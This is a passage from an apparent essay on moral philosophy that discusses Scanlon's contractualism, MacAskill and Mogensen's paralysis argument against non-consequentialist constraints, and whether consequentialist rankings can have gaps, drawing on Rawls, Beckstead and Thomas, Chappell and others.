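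Rawls also could not apply his principle of putting the worst off first unchanged to the long run. If the first generation is the poorest, later generations cannot help it, and any saving it does makes it poorer still. The principle would therefore forbid it to save, so Rawls added a separate principle of fair saving between generations.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism covers only what people owe to one another. In Zhao's summary, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon compares the strongest objection that one person could make to a principle with the strongest that another could make to the alternatives, and does not add up different people's objections. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Engineers can free him only by interrupting a World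 Cup match that millions of people are watching. A utilitarian must at least consider whether the viewers' disappointment adds up to more than Jones's pain. For Scanlon, the engineers should free Jones because no viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

His theory avoids adding up different people's gains and losses, but it still has to compare them. Robbins would ask how we know that Jones's pain is worse than a viewer's disappointment. We could reply that we can tell roughly, but a utilitarian can say the same about rough sums.

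Refusing to add up different people's complaints also has awkward results. The medic could raise Ana's chance of survival by 60 percentage points, or raise Ben's by 40, Carla's by 50 and Dev's by 30. If we compare complaints one at a time, Ana has the strongest, so the medic should treat her and save 0.6 lives on average instead of 1.2. Scanlon allows larger numbers to break a tie between equally serious complaints, and he considers letting numbers count when the complaints are close in seriousness. That would probably give the right answer here, but only by allowing some adding.

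### The paralysis argument

People who reject consequentialism because nobody can foresee the distant future may hope to rely on constraints, such as a rule against causing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, contend that our ignorance creates a worse problem for them than for consequentialists. Most non-consequentialists think the reason not to cause a harm is stronger than the reason to prevent one or to provide an equal benefit. In MacAskill and Mogensen's example, anyone who shakes a box of enchanted dice gains a dollar and either saves a life or kills someone, with about equal chances. Someone who accepts the constraint should leave the box alone, because saving one person doesn't make up for killing another.

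Driving to the supermarket resembles shaking the box. It changes who will be born, and some of those people will cause fatal accidents while others prevent them. To see the effect, score a death that we cause as −3, a death that we merely allow as −1, and a life saved as +1 either way. If an unforeseeable event is equally likely to be a death or a rescue, then

going out: ½ × (−3) + ½ × 1 = −1

staying at home: ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0

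With a thousand such events, going out scores −1,000, and no errand is worth that much. Even saving a child's life adds only 1 and sets off many more unforeseeable events. So it seems we should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this as absurd and conclude that non-consequentialists must give up some central part of their view.

MacAskill and Mogensen consider several replies to the argument. Lenman suggests that we can ignore effects that nobody could foresee, but any fixed probability cut-off seems arbitrary. Someone who ignores a tiny risk of killing one person should reconsider if the same tiny risk is of killing a million. Another reply is that we don't cause harms that other people freely choose to commit. Yet most people think it wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if he would otherwise buy them elsewhere. A third reply is that staying still can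 also cause harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there, you suffocate her. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that such cases leave them unsure whether the argument recommends complete stillness, but they think that whatever else it might recommend would be almost as unattractive.

The most promising reply is that the trip is fair to everyone because it makes nobody's prospects worse. They answer with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a town considers buying an ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more patients on board. They think most people would still find the ambulance unacceptable even if it cut each resident's risk of death from 5 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

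This argument is less decisive than it looks. Most people accept a vaccination programme that prevents 100 deaths and causes one, because it improves everyone's chances of survival. So a non-consequentialist can forbid running people over and permit acts that make nobody's prospects worse. But she will then be judging a very large class of acts by their expected effects on each person, which brings her closer to consequentialism where she hoped to avoid it.

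MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution, in which an act aimed at improving the distant future can have expected benefits large enough to outweigh the unforeseeable harms. On this view, only a life devoted to the far future is permissible, so non-consequentialists could no longer complain that consequentialism asks too much.

### A consequentialism with gaps

A consequentialist can also leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, and may choose any option that no available alternative beats. *Puzzles for Some*, a reply to Chappell, defends a looser version. It accepts comparisons between particular worlds when they are described concretely, and finds an overall ranking by well-being useful in some contexts. But it finds no reason to believe that such a ranking exists for every imaginable population, as the impossibility theorems assume.

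The author applies the same attitude to a puzzle from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. You have one year to live and can swap it for a ticket that gives you a 99.9% chance of ten years and otherwise kills you at once. Two tickets give a 99.8% chance of 100 years, three a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years, and so on. Each extra ticket looks worth taking, but someone who takes 10,000 has less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving. Beckstead and Thomas proved that every theory must either permit refusing enormous gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, accept almost certain death for a chance at a large enough prize, or give up transitivity.

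The author would draw balls from an urn, take a ticket for each black ball and stop at the first ball of another colour. If 99% of the balls are black, he would take 99 tickets on average and have a 91% chance of survival. If 99.9% are black, he would take 999 on average and have a 50% chance. Choosing the urn therefore raises the original question again. Chappell commented that the author had replaced the question of which gambles are worth taking with a procedure for deciding. In Bales's terms, this is a decision procedure without a criterion, which may be what some people mean when they call consequentialism only a heuristic. Those people can say they are happy with the procedure's results, but they can't say it is accurate, because there is nothing for it to approximate.

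Chappell also complains that non-consequentialists look better than utilitarians only because, like skilled politicians, they keep quiet about hard cases. "Gaps in a theory shouldn't be mistaken for solutions," he writes. This is a fair criticism of someone who hasn't worked out an answer, but less fair to someone who argues that there is none, as Raz did about options like the two lives open to the woman with the job offer. If a question has no answer, a theory that supplied one would be wrong, and an incomplete theory could be true.

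Gaps in the ranking do not fit the thesis neatly, however. Under Sen's partial comparability, they appear where gains and losses are close in size, whether they affect two people or two million. It is also hard to confine gaps to large changes. By Sher's theorem, consistent weights for every small tax reform together imply a ranking of very different tax systems, so anyone who can't rank the systems should expect to find small reforms that she can't rank either.

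People who must act where there is a gap need another basis for deciding, such as a promise, a vote or a coin toss. How often they need one depends on the choices they face. Budolfson and Spears, in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, play down the worry that governments can't make policy with confidence until philosophers settle the central questions of population ethics. A government can stockpile vaccines if every plausible ranking favours doing so, even if it doesn't know whether trillions of barely happy people would be better than a small, blissful population.
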